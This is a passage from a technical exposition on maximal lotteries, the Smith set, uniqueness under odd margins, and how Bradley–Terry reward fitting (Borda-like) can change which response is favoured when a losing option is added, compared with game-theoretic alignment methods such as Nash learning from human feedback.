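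Random rankings are an extreme assumption, since most people would prefer a helpful answer to gibberish. Liu and colleagues also analyse a model in which some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits. They prove that with a fixed number of at least three people, the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls to zero as the number of responses grows. The Smith set therefore rarely contains only one response when there are many, though this result doesn't show that it contains all of them.

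The lottery can still give no probability to some options inside the Smith set, as it does with d and k. But if almost every option is in the Smith set, the group needs the sizes of the margins to find out which ones get probability.

### Ordered groups of language model responses

Liu and colleagues assume that no two responses to the same prompt tie, which is always true when an odd number of people each give a strict ranking. They prove that the responses then split into ordered groups in exactly one way. Every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one, and each group is either a single response or a set whose members all lie on one majority cycle.

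The top group is the Smith set. The second group is the Smith set of what remains after deleting the first, and so on. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the top group of n responses in about n² steps, and repeating it produces the full list in about n³ steps.

They then prove that Nash learning from human feedback gives positive probability only to responses in the top group, in the limit where the penalty for moving away from the starting model goes to zero. If a developer blocks every response in the top group, the solution moves to the second group, since that is now the Smith set.

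When the top group has three responses, the solution is unique and gives all three positive probability. With four or more, it may leave some out. In one of their examples, four responses lie on a majority cycle and every majority is two to one. The fourth response beats the first but loses to the second and third. The only solution gives one third to each of the first three, and the fourth wins only 4/9 of its comparisons with responses drawn from this solution.

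The split into single responses and cycles depends on the no-tie assumption. If two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, the Smith set S contains both, but they don't form a cycle. The containment result holds without the assumption. The proof of ML(A) = ML(S) uses only the fact that every member of S beats every option outside it. This is true by definition, so a member can't tie with an outside option. Ties within S or among the outside options don't affect the proof.

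### Which payoffs keep the lottery inside

Training doesn't have to use win rates themselves as payoffs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the win rate t with a payoff Ψ(t), where Ψ can be any function that is continuous at 1/2. The trained policy maximises its average payoff against the worst-case opponent. They ask which functions guarantee that every optimal policy stays in the Smith set, whatever people's preferences are. Again assuming no ties, they prove that the guarantee holds exactly when Ψ meets two conditions:

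- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t;
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

Subtracting Ψ(1/2) from every payoff makes these conditions easier to read and doesn't change the optimal policies. A tie then has a payoff of zero. The first condition means that the payoff of x against y is the negative of the payoff of y against x, and the second means that a loss has a negative payoff. Together, they make the payoffs behave like margins on a different scale, with the same winners and therefore the same Smith set. The conditions are sufficient because the proof of ML(A) = ML(S) uses only these properties.

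The win rate itself meets both conditions, and so does the log-odds payoff log(t/(1 − t)), as long as no preference is unanimous. (A unanimous preference would make the log-odds infinite.)

Losing must have a lower payoff than a tie, or an optimal policy can give positive probability to a response outside the Smith set. Suppose there are only two responses and x beats y, but y's payoff against x is zero or more. Always choosing y then guarantees zero. Always choosing x guarantees no more than that, because the opponent can also choose x and force a tie. So either always choosing y is optimal, or every optimal policy mixes x and y. In both cases, some optimal policy gives y positive probability, although the Smith set contains only x.

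The first condition rules out payoffs that weigh wins and losses differently. Shi and colleagues show this with two games, one with four responses and one with six.

For the first game, let the payoff be the margin as a share of voters, doubled for losses. Three responses form a cycle in which each win is by 80% to 20%, so the payoff is 0.6 for a win and −1.2 for a loss. All three beat a fourth response by 52% to 48%. Suppose the opponent picks one of the three at random. A policy that chooses from the cycle is equally likely to tie, win or lose, so its average payoff is −0.2. The fourth response always loses, but its payoff is −0.08. No policy can do better than −0.08 against this opponent, and always choosing the fourth response guarantees at least that much against any opponent. The only optimal policy is therefore to always choose the fourth response, even though it loses to every other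 response.

Doubling wins instead of losses causes a different failure. Take two cycles of three responses, again with 80% wins inside each cycle. Every response in the top cycle beats every response in the bottom one by 52% to 48%. If both players choose at random from the same cycle, the policy's average payoff is (0 + 1.2 − 0.6)/3 = 0.2. If they choose from different cycles, it is 0.08 when the policy has the top cycle and −0.04 when it has the bottom one. If the policy always used the top cycle, the opponent could hold it to 0.08 by using the bottom one. The policy can guarantee at most 0.12, and to do so it must use the bottom cycle, which is outside the Smith set, one third of the time.

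Both examples rely on continuity at 1/2, which makes narrow results pay almost the same as a tie. Without continuity, other payoffs can keep the policy in the Smith set. Shi and colleagues show that a payoff does so if it has just three values, one for any loss, a higher one for a tie and a still higher one for any win. The two gaps between these values don't have to be equal.

They prove that selecting a Condorcet winner, when there is one, also requires only a weaker condition: the payoff for a win must be at least as high as for a tie, and the payoff for a loss must be lower than for a tie. The full symmetry condition matters when the Smith set contains a cycle. A trained preference model can violate that condition if its win rates for the two orders of a pair don't sum to one.

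Their theorem remains true if ties are allowed. The proof that ML(A) = ML(S) shows that the two conditions are still sufficient. They are also still necessary, because the games that show their necessity contain no ties between different responses.

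## Ties and the loss of a unique lottery

A new option that strictly loses to a maximal lottery gets no probability. If the expected margin is zero, the old lottery remains maximal, but there may be new maximal lotteries as well, some of which may give the new option positive probability.

In the smallest example, the menu contains only a, so the maximal lottery selects a with certainty. If z is added and ten voters split 5–5 between the two, selecting a with certainty is still maximal, but so are selecting z with certainty and every mixture of the two. The group may keep a, but the tie gives it no reason to prefer a to z.

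A menu has either one maximal lottery or infinitely many. If p and q are two different maximal lotteries, the expected margin of any mixture of them over an option y is a weighted average of their own expected margins, g_p(y) and g_q(y). Neither margin is negative, so every mixture of p and q is also maximal.

### Why odd margins leave only one lottery

If the margin between every two different options is an odd integer, there is exactly one maximal lottery. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1997) proved this for all games of the kind described earlier in *A Theorem on Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, traces the result to a 1992 theorem by Fisher and Ryan, who treated games in which every margin is 1 or −1.

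The proof needs one fact about determinants. Take any k options and write their margins in a square table, with M(x,y) in row x and column y. Now look for numbers v(x), one for each of these options, that satisfy

Σ v(x) · M(x,y) = 0 for every y among the k options.

Setting every v(x) to zero always gives a solution. There are other solutions exactly when the determinant of the table, a number computed by adding and subtracting products of its entries, is zero.

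When k is even and all margins between different options are odd, the determinant is odd and therefore not zero. Whether the determinant is odd depends only on which entries are odd, so we can replace every margin between different options with 1 and keep the zeros on the diagonal. If we multiply this simpler table by itself, the entry in row x and column y of the product counts the options that differ from both x and y. That count is k − 1 on the diagonal, which is odd, and k − 2 elsewhere, which is even. The product therefore has the same pattern of odd and even entries as the identity matrix. Since the identity matrix has determinant 1, the product's determinant is odd. It is also the square of the simpler table's determinant, so the simpler table's determinant is odd, and so is the original one.

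The support of a maximal lottery therefore has an odd number of options. Every option in the support has an expected margin of zero, so the lottery's probabilities solve the equations above on the support. If the support had an even number of options, all the probabilities would have to be zero.

Let p and q be two maximal lotteries, and let T be the set of options to which at least one of them gives positive probability. The half-and-half mixture of p and q is maximal and has support T. So T has an odd number of options, and the mixture has an expected margin of zero over each of them. Since g_p and g_q are never negative, both are zero everywhere on T. Therefore p and q solve the same equations.

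For any option w in T, the combination q(w) · p − p(w) · q also solves the equations, and its value at w is zero. It is therefore a solution on the other options in T. There is an even number of these, so all its values are zero. Adding them up gives q(w) − p(w) = 0, because the probabilities in each lottery sum to one. This holds for every w in T, so p and q are the same lottery.

### Which votes produce odd margins

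When an odd number of voters have strict rankings, every margin is odd. The votes for x over y and the votes for y over x add up to an odd number, so their difference is odd. The same argument works whenever each voter picks one option from every pair, even if those picks don't form a consistent ranking.

The number of votes can also differ from pair to pair, as long as it is always odd. This is useful for comparison data, where different people judge different pairs. Suppose two of three people prefer a to b, four of five prefer b to c, and the only person who compares c with a prefers c. The margins are 1, 3 and 1, as in the original five-voter example, so the only maximal lottery gives 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c.

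Uniqueness also holds if the group uses win rates instead of headcounts. The margins are then 1/3, 3/5 and 1. Multiplying them all by 15 gives the odd numbers 5, 9 and 15 without changing which lotteries are maximal. The same scaling works in general because any collection of odd denominators has an odd common multiple. However, win rates can produce a different lottery from headcounts. Here they give 9/29 to a, 15/29 to b and 5/29 to c, because the single judgement between c and a now counts as a unanimous result.

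Indifference can make a margin even. If one of three voters prefers a to b, another prefers b to a and the third is indifferent, a and b tie. If every pair has an even number of strict votes, all margins are even, and the theorem applies only if dividing them by a common factor makes them all odd. For example, margins of 2, 6 and 10 meet this condition because halving them gives 1, 3 and 5.

Kreweras's version uses only the signs of the margins, so every margin is 1 or −1 unless two options tie. It therefore has a unique lottery whenever there are no pairwise ties.

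### What happens when an option ties with the lottery

A new option can tie with the lottery as a whole even if it ties with none of the options in it. To find out what follows from such a tie, we need a property called strict complementarity. Every menu has a maximal lottery p for which each option y has either

p(y) > 0 or g_p(y) > 0.

So p either gives the option positive probability or has a strictly positive expected margin over it, but not both, because its expected margin over every option in its support is zero. Alan Goldman and Albert Tucker published the general result for linear programs in 1956. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) derives the version for symmetric games from an earlier theorem of Tucker's.

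We can prove it for one option z at a time. The claim is that some maximal lottery has a positive expected margin over z, or some maximal lottery uses z. Suppose no maximal lottery has a positive expected margin over z. Then no nonnegative weights p satisfy g_p(y) ≥ 0 for every y together with g_p(z) > 0. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities without a solution, then supplies nonnegative weights q such that

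M(x,z) + Σ q(y) · M(x,y) ≤ 0 for every option x, summing over all y.

If we add 1 to the weight that q gives z, the left side becomes the total margin of x against the new weights, which is never positive. Dividing the weights by their sum therefore gives a lottery that no option beats and that puts positive probability on z.

Averaging suitable maximal lotteries, one chosen for each option, gives a single maximal lottery that deals with all the options at once. A maximal lottery's probabilities and its expected margins against the options are never negative, so positive values cannot cancel out in the average. The average therefore gives each option a positive probability or has a positive expected margin against it.

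A lottery p with this property gives positive probability to every option that has positive probability in any maximal lottery. If another maximal lottery q gave positive probability to an option outside p's support, p would have a positive expected margin over that option and hence over q, which is impossible because q is maximal. The support of p is therefore the essential set, which Laslier studied. All strictly complementary lotteries have this support, as von Stengel notes for the corresponding solutions of linear programs.

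A unique maximal lottery must be strictly complementary, meaning that every option it does not use strictly loses to it. Suppose p is the only maximal lottery on A and a new option z has g_p(z) = 0. Then p is still maximal on the larger menu, but it is not strictly complementary there, because it neither uses z nor has a positive expected margin over z. So p is no longer the only maximal lottery. Every other maximal lottery gives z positive probability, because otherwise it would already have been maximal on A.

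When A has several maximal lotteries, z can tie with one of them and still get no probability in any maximal lottery on A + z. In the earlier example where x and y split ten voters 5–5, z tied with the mixture that gave y probability 3/4, but got no probability because it strictly lost to other maximal mixtures. In general, some maximal lottery on A + z gives z positive probability if and only if no maximal lottery on A has a positive expected margin over z. The "only if" direction follows from the stronger stability result. For the "if" direction, take a strictly complementary lottery on A + z. If it gave z no probability, it would be maximal on A and have a positive expected margin over z, which the condition rules out.

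If all margins are odd, a maximal lottery cannot tie with an option it doesn't use. Suppose the lottery p has support T and ties with an option z outside T. Then p has an expected margin of zero against every option in T and against z. Either T or T with z added has an even number of options, so the table of margins for that set would have determinant zero, which is impossible with odd margins. Brandl uses this argument to show that a game with several optimal strategies must contain an even-sized table with determinant zero.

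Brandl also proves that a unique maximal lottery always has an odd number of options in its support, even when the margins are not odd. Suppose a unique lottery p had an even support S. Removing one option i from S leaves an odd number of options, and the determinant of their margin table is zero, because swapping rows with columns leaves a determinant unchanged but here also reverses its sign. Some weights v on the remaining options, not all zero, therefore have a total margin of zero over each of those options. We can choose the sign of v so that its total margin over i is not negative. Adding a small multiple of v to p and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives a new lottery. Options outside S strictly lost to p, so they do not beat the new lottery if the change is small enough. The options in S do not beat it either, so p was not unique.

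If a computation returns a maximal lottery over two options, or any other even number, other maximal lotteries also exist, but an odd support does not guarantee that the lottery is unique.

### Several lotteries without any pairwise tie

A menu can have several maximal lotteries even if no two options on it tie. Take eight voters:

- three voters rank a first, then z, b, c;
- two voters rank z first, then b, c, a;
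- two voters rank c first, then a, b, z;
- one voter ranks c first, then b, a, z.

Without z, the other three options form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes. The only maximal lottery gives each a probability of 1/3. When z joins, it loses to a by four votes and beats b and c by two votes each:

| Margin of | over a | over b | over c | over z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
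| a | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| b | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| c | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| z | −4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The old lottery's expected margin over z is (4 − 2 − 2)/3 = 0, so it stays maximal but loses its uniqueness. Another maximal lottery gives 1/4 to a, 1/2 to c and 1/4 to z. Its expected margins are:

- over a: 1/2 · 2 − 1/4 · 4 = 0;
- over b: 1/4 · 2 − 1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 2 = 0;
- over c: −1/4 · 2 + 1/4 · 2 = 0;
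- over z: 1/4 · 4 − 1/2 · 2 = 0.

Every mixture of the two lotteries is also maximal, and no other lottery is. Across these mixtures, the probability of z rises from 0 to 1/4 as that of b falls from 1/3 to 0. A group could therefore give either z or b probability 0 and still use a maximal lottery.

Checking the menu for pairwise ties would not have revealed this. The group has to compute the lottery's expected margin over z. Halving the margins makes them all odd except the one between a and z, which becomes 2, so a single even margin is enough to break the theorem's guarantee. If only the signs of the margins counted, the lottery would be unique, with probability 1/3 each for a, c and z.

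### An unused option can remove some of the lotteries

As the example with x and y showed, a new option can remove some of several maximal lotteries without getting any probability itself. Consider four voters:

- two voters rank a first, then c, b;
- one voter ranks b first, then a, c;
- one voter ranks c first, then b, a.

Options a and b tie, so every mixture of them is maximal when they are the only options. Option c loses to a by two votes and beats b by two votes. A mixture that puts probability t on a has an expected margin over c of 2t − 2(1 − t) = 4t − 2, so only mixtures with t at least 1/2 remain maximal after c is added. Since c strictly loses to some of these, the stronger stability result implies that no maximal lottery gives c positive probability.

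The half-and-half mixture ties with c and remains maximal, so a maximal lottery can use options outside the Schwartz set, a refinement of the Smith set. A non-empty set of options is undominated if no option outside it beats any option inside it. The Schwartz set is the union of all undominated sets that contain no smaller undominated set.

In the four-voter example, {a} is undominated because a ties with b and beats c. Any undominated set that contains b must also contain c, which beats b, and then a, which beats c. Such a set isn't minimal, because it contains the smaller undominated set {a}. The Schwartz set is therefore {a}, but the half-and-half mixture gives b probability 1/2.

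The Smith set is the larger set {a, b, c}, because a doesn't beat b and b doesn't beat c. The mixture therefore stays inside it.

At least one maximal lottery always lies inside the Schwartz set. A lottery that is maximal on a smallest undominated set D is also maximal on the whole menu, because no option outside D beats any member of D, so none beats the lottery. If there is only one maximal lottery, its support therefore lies in the Schwartz set. In the example, the lottery inside the Schwartz set selects a with certainty.

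### Choosing one lottery to report

A group that needs a single answer has to pick one lottery from the set of maximal lotteries, and its method can undo the stability of the set. Two natural choices are the midpoint of the set and the lottery with the highest entropy. (The entropy of a lottery is −Σ p(x) log p(x), which is larger when probability is spread more evenly. When the set is not a line segment, its centre of mass can replace the midpoint.)

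In the four-voter example, the midpoint and highest-entropy methods both start by giving a and b probability 1/2 each. After c joins, the probability of a ranges from 1/2 to 1 across the maximal lotteries, so the midpoint moves to 3/4. A group using the midpoint would change its lottery because of c, even though c didn't beat the old lottery and has probability 0 in every maximal lottery. The highest-entropy lottery still gives a and b probability 1/2 each.

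Choosing the highest-entropy maximal lottery gives the same protection whenever the new option z strictly loses to some old maximal lottery, because the new set of maximal lotteries is then part of the old set. If z doesn't beat the highest-entropy lottery, that lottery stays in the set and still has the highest entropy. The midpoint can change even if z doesn't beat it, because removing lotteries at one end of the set shifts it.

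When a new option z ties with the unique maximal lottery, the set of maximal lotteries grows, and choosing among them by entropy may no longer select the old one. The table compares the two methods in three examples, and the old lottery remains maximal in all of them.

| New option | Old choice | New midpoint | New highest-entropy lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c joins a and b (four voters) | 1/2 a, 1/2 b | 3/4 a, 1/4 b | 1/2 a, 1/2 b |
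| z joins a (ten voters) | a with certainty | 1/2 a, 1/2 z | 1/2 a, 1/2 z |
| z joins a, b and c (eight voters) | 1/3 each | 7/24 a, 1/6 b, 5/12 c, 1/8 z | about 29% a, 18% b, 41% c, 12% z |

In the ten-voter example, no method that treats all options equally and all voters equally can keep choosing a with certainty. Swapping the names of a and z changes only which five voters prefer which option. The method must therefore give both options the same probability, so the lottery changes from a with certainty to a and z with probability one half each. Brandl and colleagues use a similar symmetry argument to show which lotteries a voting rule must allow when two options tie.

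A method that favours older options can preserve the old choice whenever it remains maximal. It chooses among the maximal lotteries by minimizing the newest option's probability, then the next newest's, and so on. Suppose it selects p, and a new option z doesn't beat p. Then p is still maximal and gives z zero probability, so the method keeps only the maximal lotteries that do the same. These were all maximal before z arrived, and p was already the method's choice among them, so the method selects p again.

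The drawback is that the order of arrival can determine the outcome. In the ten-voter example, the group selects whichever of a and z arrived first. A committee may have good reason to keep its current policy in a tie, but choosing an election winner by who registered first would be harder to defend.

Choosing the maximal lottery with the highest entropy also means that adding a near-copy of one option can reduce the probability of another. Suppose one voter ranks a above b and another ranks b above a, so the method gives each option probability 1/2. Now add b′, a variant of b that both voters rank next to b, giving the rankings a, b, b′ and b′, b, a. All margins are zero, so every lottery is maximal. The highest-entropy lottery gives each option 1/3, so adding b′ reduces the probability of a from 1/2 to 1/3.

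The full set of maximal lotteries doesn't have this problem. In that set, a can have any probability from zero to one, both before and after the variant is added. Adding variants of one option doesn't change which probabilities the other options can have, a property Brandl and Brandt call cloning-consistency. A method for picking one lottery from the set may not have this property.

When several lotteries are maximal, a linear-programming solver normally reports just one, often without the user noticing that there are others. The simplex method returns a corner of the set of maximal lotteries, so in the eight-voter example it would return one of the two lotteries at the ends of the range. Regularised training instead favours lotteries close to the reference policy.

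### How rare these ties are

Brandl and colleagues describe an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, and prove that electorates with several maximal lotteries are nowhere dense. This means that every region of possible electorates, however small, contains a smaller region where the maximal lottery is always unique. The result holds because any set of fractions has another close to it that an odd number of voters could produce, and by the odd-margin theorem that one has a unique maximal lottery. Any sufficiently small change in its fractions also preserves uniqueness.

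Strict complementarity explains why the lottery stays unique after small changes. Options outside the support strictly lose to the lottery and still do after a small enough change. The equations on the support have a single solution, which changes only slightly. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* shows that this robustness can fail for Nash equilibria in games with more than two players.

If the margins come from a continuous probability distribution, the maximal lottery is unique with probability one. Brandl's argument is that every even-sized table of margins then has a non-zero determinant with probability one. He also calculates the probability that each set of options is the support when the margins are, for example, independent normal variables with mean zero. With n options, this probability is 1/2^(n−1) for each set with an odd number of members and zero for each set with an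 even number.

In this model, the support contains half the menu on average, or 15 of 30 options. In the election simulations mentioned earlier, the average was below four. Independent margins are therefore a poor model of how many options real voters would leave in the lottery, although the conclusion about ties holds for any continuous distribution.

Small groups of voters can easily tie, because their margins are whole numbers. If ten people choose between two options by flipping fair coins, the chance of a 5–5 split is about 25%. With a thousand people, it is still about 2.5%. A panel can avoid ties by having an odd number of members and requiring each member to pick one option from every pair.

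Adding one voter with a strict ranking, whatever that ranking is, also restores uniqueness. Brandl and Brandt point out that an electorate with strict rankings can have several maximal lotteries only if the number of voters is even, and one more voter makes it odd. Most familiar rules lack this property. Under plurality voting, for example, if a and b tie for the most first places and the new voter puts c first, a and b can remain tied.

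The new voter's ranking affects which lottery becomes the unique one. In the eight-voter example, adding a ninth voter with the ranking a, b, c, z makes the unique lottery 3/7 a, 1/7 b and 3/7 c. If that voter moves z to the top without reordering the others, the 1/7 probability moves from b to z.

This influence does not fade as the electorate grows. Suppose each of the eight voters is replaced by 100 people with the same ranking, and one more person is added. If that person ranks the options a, b, c, z, then a, b and c each get about 33% and z gets nothing. If they rank them z, a, b, c, then a gets about 25%, b gets nothing, c gets about 50% and z gets about 25%. These two results are close to the ends of the range of maximal lotteries for the original 800 people. In a large electorate, one extra voter cannot move the result far outside that range.

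## Adding a losing option under scalar rewards and under maximal lotteries

To train language models on human comparisons, developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than aim for a maximal lottery. They fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. When people disagree, adding a response that loses to the current favourite can change which response scores highest.

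### How comparisons become a single score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response x a score r(x) and predicts that the win rate of x over y is

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean a win rate of 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

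When people disagree, there may be no scores that reproduce all the win rates, and the fitted scores are then a compromise among them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that this can happen even if every individual follows a Bradley–Terry model, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be one itself.

To see which compromise, suppose the data cover every pair equally often. A small increase in r(x) improves the fit if x wins more often than the scores predict, on average over its opponents, and worsens it if x wins less often. At the best fit no small change helps, so for every x

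average observed win rate of x = average of σ(r(x) − r(z)) over all options z.

Comparing x with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The right side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every option, so an option has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

Ranking options by average win rate is the Borda count, in which an option earns one point each time a voter prefers it to a rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry fitting produces this ranking when the data come from people with different preferences. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

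The ranking stays the same if developers add the usual penalty on large scores. The same ranking also holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, the higher a response's average win rate, the larger the factor by which this method increases its probability.

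### How a losing colour changes the favourite

An average win rate depends on the opponents. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so blue wins 3–2. Then green joins, and the rankings are:

- red, green, blue (two people);
- blue, red, green (three people).

Green loses to blue by 3–2 and to red by 5–0. No voter has changed their mind about red and blue, but the Borda scores are now 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Red gets five points from the comparison with green and blue gets three, which more than makes up for blue's one-vote lead over red.

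Solving the equation above gives the fitted win rates:

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The fit matches the average win rates of 70% for red, 60% for blue and 20% for green, but only by reversing the majority between red and blue.

The maximal lottery selects blue with certainty before and after green is added. Blue beats green by one vote, so green doesn't beat the lottery, and the basic stability result applies. Red's larger win over green has no effect because the lottery never selects red.

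How often green appears in the data also matters. If the pairs come from random draws of two responses, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than 20% of the draws. A much smaller change is enough in an example from Shirali and colleagues, where two equally common types of people compare three responses and the first two responses appear equally often. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second response to the first, even with unlimited data. The second response beats each of the others by a narrow majority, so the maximal lottery would select it at either share.

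They found the same sensitivity using a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much each political group favoured each answer, then computed the answers' average win rates. Moderately shifting how often each answer served as an opponent changed which one came first.

In the colour example, everyone ranks green directly below red, as they might rank a poorer version of the same answer. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so a pool of sampled responses can easily favour whichever answer has the most weak variants. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) tested a related problem by adding near-duplicates to a set of answers to one prompt, using language models as judges. The standard fit changed significantly more than one that gives less weight to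 responses resembling others.

The guarantee for the weighted version assumes that similar responses have similar win rates. Green doesn't meet this assumption, since everyone prefers red to it. Even if red and green each had half of blue's weight, red would come first, with an average win rate of 57.5% against blue's 55%.

### The test with two and three colours

Besides the cyclic population described earlier, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B on both versions of the colour example. For each version they again generated 2,048 synthetic comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and a person, and recording which colour that person ranked higher. They trained one copy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise a fitted reward, and another with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, which is designed to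 find the maximal lottery.

| Colours available | PPO on a fitted reward | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red and blue | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| Red, blue and green | almost always red | almost always blue |

Self-play also scores responses by average win rate, but the opponents are other responses drawn from the model during training. Red scores higher than blue only while green makes up more than 20% of these draws. Green always scores lower than red, so training makes it rarer, and blue then scores highest. Red and green each win only 40% of their comparisons with blue, so once the model answers blue nearly every time, training does not move it towards either.

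The results match the predictions from the votes, so the experiment mainly adds evidence that training an actual language model can reach these outcomes. The test was as simple as the cyclic one. Blue was the Condorcet winner on both menus, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixed lottery keeps its probabilities when a losing option is added. The cyclic test didn't either, because it used the same three colours throughout.

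The two methods also used different information. PPO used a learned reward model, while self-play looked up in the data the share of voters who preferred one colour to another. A learned preference model could have made mistakes that the lookup avoided. Neither run used the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe this as a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which their paper defines as Arrow's condition. But the experiment added an option without changing anyone's opinions, so it tested the stability property instead. To test Arrow's condition, they could have kept all three colours and moved green in some of the rankings. That can change the lottery's probabilities. If one of the three people who put blue first moved green to the top, the majorities would form a cycle, and the lottery would give 3/5 to blue and 1/5 each to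 red and green. Red's probability would rise from zero even though nobody had changed how they ranked red against blue.

*EGGROLL-IPO*, a later paper by Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues, tests a training method that tries random changes to a model. The method needs only one score per trial, so many people can contribute preferences to a shared model. Scoring each comparison as a win or a loss leads back to the Borda count, so the paper uses a loss function that targets the maximal lottery. This loss function did better than win-or-loss scoring in three controlled experiments, including one on independence of irrelevant alternatives.

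### Fixed and refitted rewards

The colour reversal happens because developers refit the reward after adding green. If they keep the reward they fitted to red and blue, and that reward scores green below blue, blue still has the highest score.

A fixed reward also preserves the relative probabilities of the old options. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ratio of red's probability to blue's depends only on their own scores and starting probabilities. This property, which comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, is another one that researchers call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mention it to explain why another paper concludes that RLHF satisfies independence while theirs concludes that it does not.

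A fixed reward still depends on the options it was fitted to. If developers fit it to all three colours and then remove green, red keeps the highest score even though blue beats red 3–2.

Refitting is also harmless when a single Bradley–Terry model describes the whole population. Procaccia and colleagues note that the fitted scores approach the true ones as the number of comparisons per pair grows. Adding responses doesn't change the true scores, so with enough data it doesn't change the ranking. The response with the highest true score beats all the others, so the maximal lottery selects it too.

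Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for people whose utilities differ only by random noise. If the noise is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each, then under a mild further condition the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility. So again, adding a losing response can't reorder the old ones.

Developers can check for the pattern that causes trouble in the colour example, where blue beats red but red does better than blue against green. Under a Bradley–Terry model, if blue beats red, blue must also have a higher win rate than red against every third option.

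Some developers reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority label before fitting, so a 3–2 result counts the same as 5–0. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a rule called Copeland. Blue stays in first place because it is the Condorcet winner and so wins every contest. But when there are cycles, adding an option that loses to the lottery can still change which options Copeland ranks first. In the first five-voter example, a, b and c each win one contest before d is added. Option d loses 64% of its comparisons with the lottery, but it beats b and c, so it ties with a for first place.

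### When a few people care a great deal

Margins measure how many people prefer one option to another, regardless of how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company training an assistant to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% prefer the current answer to a new one that mentions the grant, the new answer loses and gets no probability in the maximal lottery. But some of the other 20% might be able to afford college only if they learn about the grant, while the majority would lose little by reading about it.

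A fitted reward makes the same choice between these two answers, because it also follows the majority when there are only two options. With more options, the Borda count can partly reflect the strength of preferences, if a person who ranks many options between two others cares more about the difference between those two. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it rules out sensitivity to the strength of preferences. He shows that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a weaker version together with several other conditions.

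On this view, red's victory might be justified, because the people who prefer red to blue rank green between the two, while those who prefer blue rank red immediately after it. But these gaps depend on which options are available. If we add navy and everyone ranks it directly below blue, the Borda scores become 11 for blue, 9 for red, 6 for navy and 4 for green. Blue is back in first place, although nobody's opinion of red or blue has changed.

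Pairwise choices seldom measure how strongly people prefer an option, so the problem is hard to fix by choosing a different voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such choices, even with unlimited data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over one with it, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The win rates are about the same, but the second choice matters far more.

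Choices can carry some information about how strong people's preferences are if people who barely care often choose almost at random. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β determines how reliably they choose the response with the higher utility.

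Suppose β is 10 and the grant information raises the utility of 20% of users by 1. If it lowers everyone else's utility by 0.1, the new answer wins about 42% of comparisons and the maximal lottery gives it no probability. If it lowers theirs by only 0.05, their choices are closer to random, and the new answer wins just over half. The new answer has the higher average utility in both cases, but the maximal lottery selects it only in the second.

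Gölz and colleagues measure the worst possible loss by dividing the highest achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves. For large β, this ratio is about β/2 for maximal lotteries, and no method can guarantee a lower one if each person supplies only one comparison. For the Borda count, the ratio is at least about β. Maximal lotteries therefore have the better guarantee, but it is still weak, since with β at 10 their average utility could be as low as about a fifth of what is achievable.

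If developers know which group each voter belongs to, they can protect minorities more directly. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the lottery with the best guaranteed win rate in whichever group it serves worst. They used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The maximal lottery for the pooled votes always selected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model did much worse with users of some languages. The proposed lottery spread its probability over four models.

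This protection comes at the cost of stability. Consider two groups of equal size:

- in the first, 35% rank a, c, b; 35% rank a, b, c; and 30% rank c, a, b;
- the second has the same rankings with a and b swapped.

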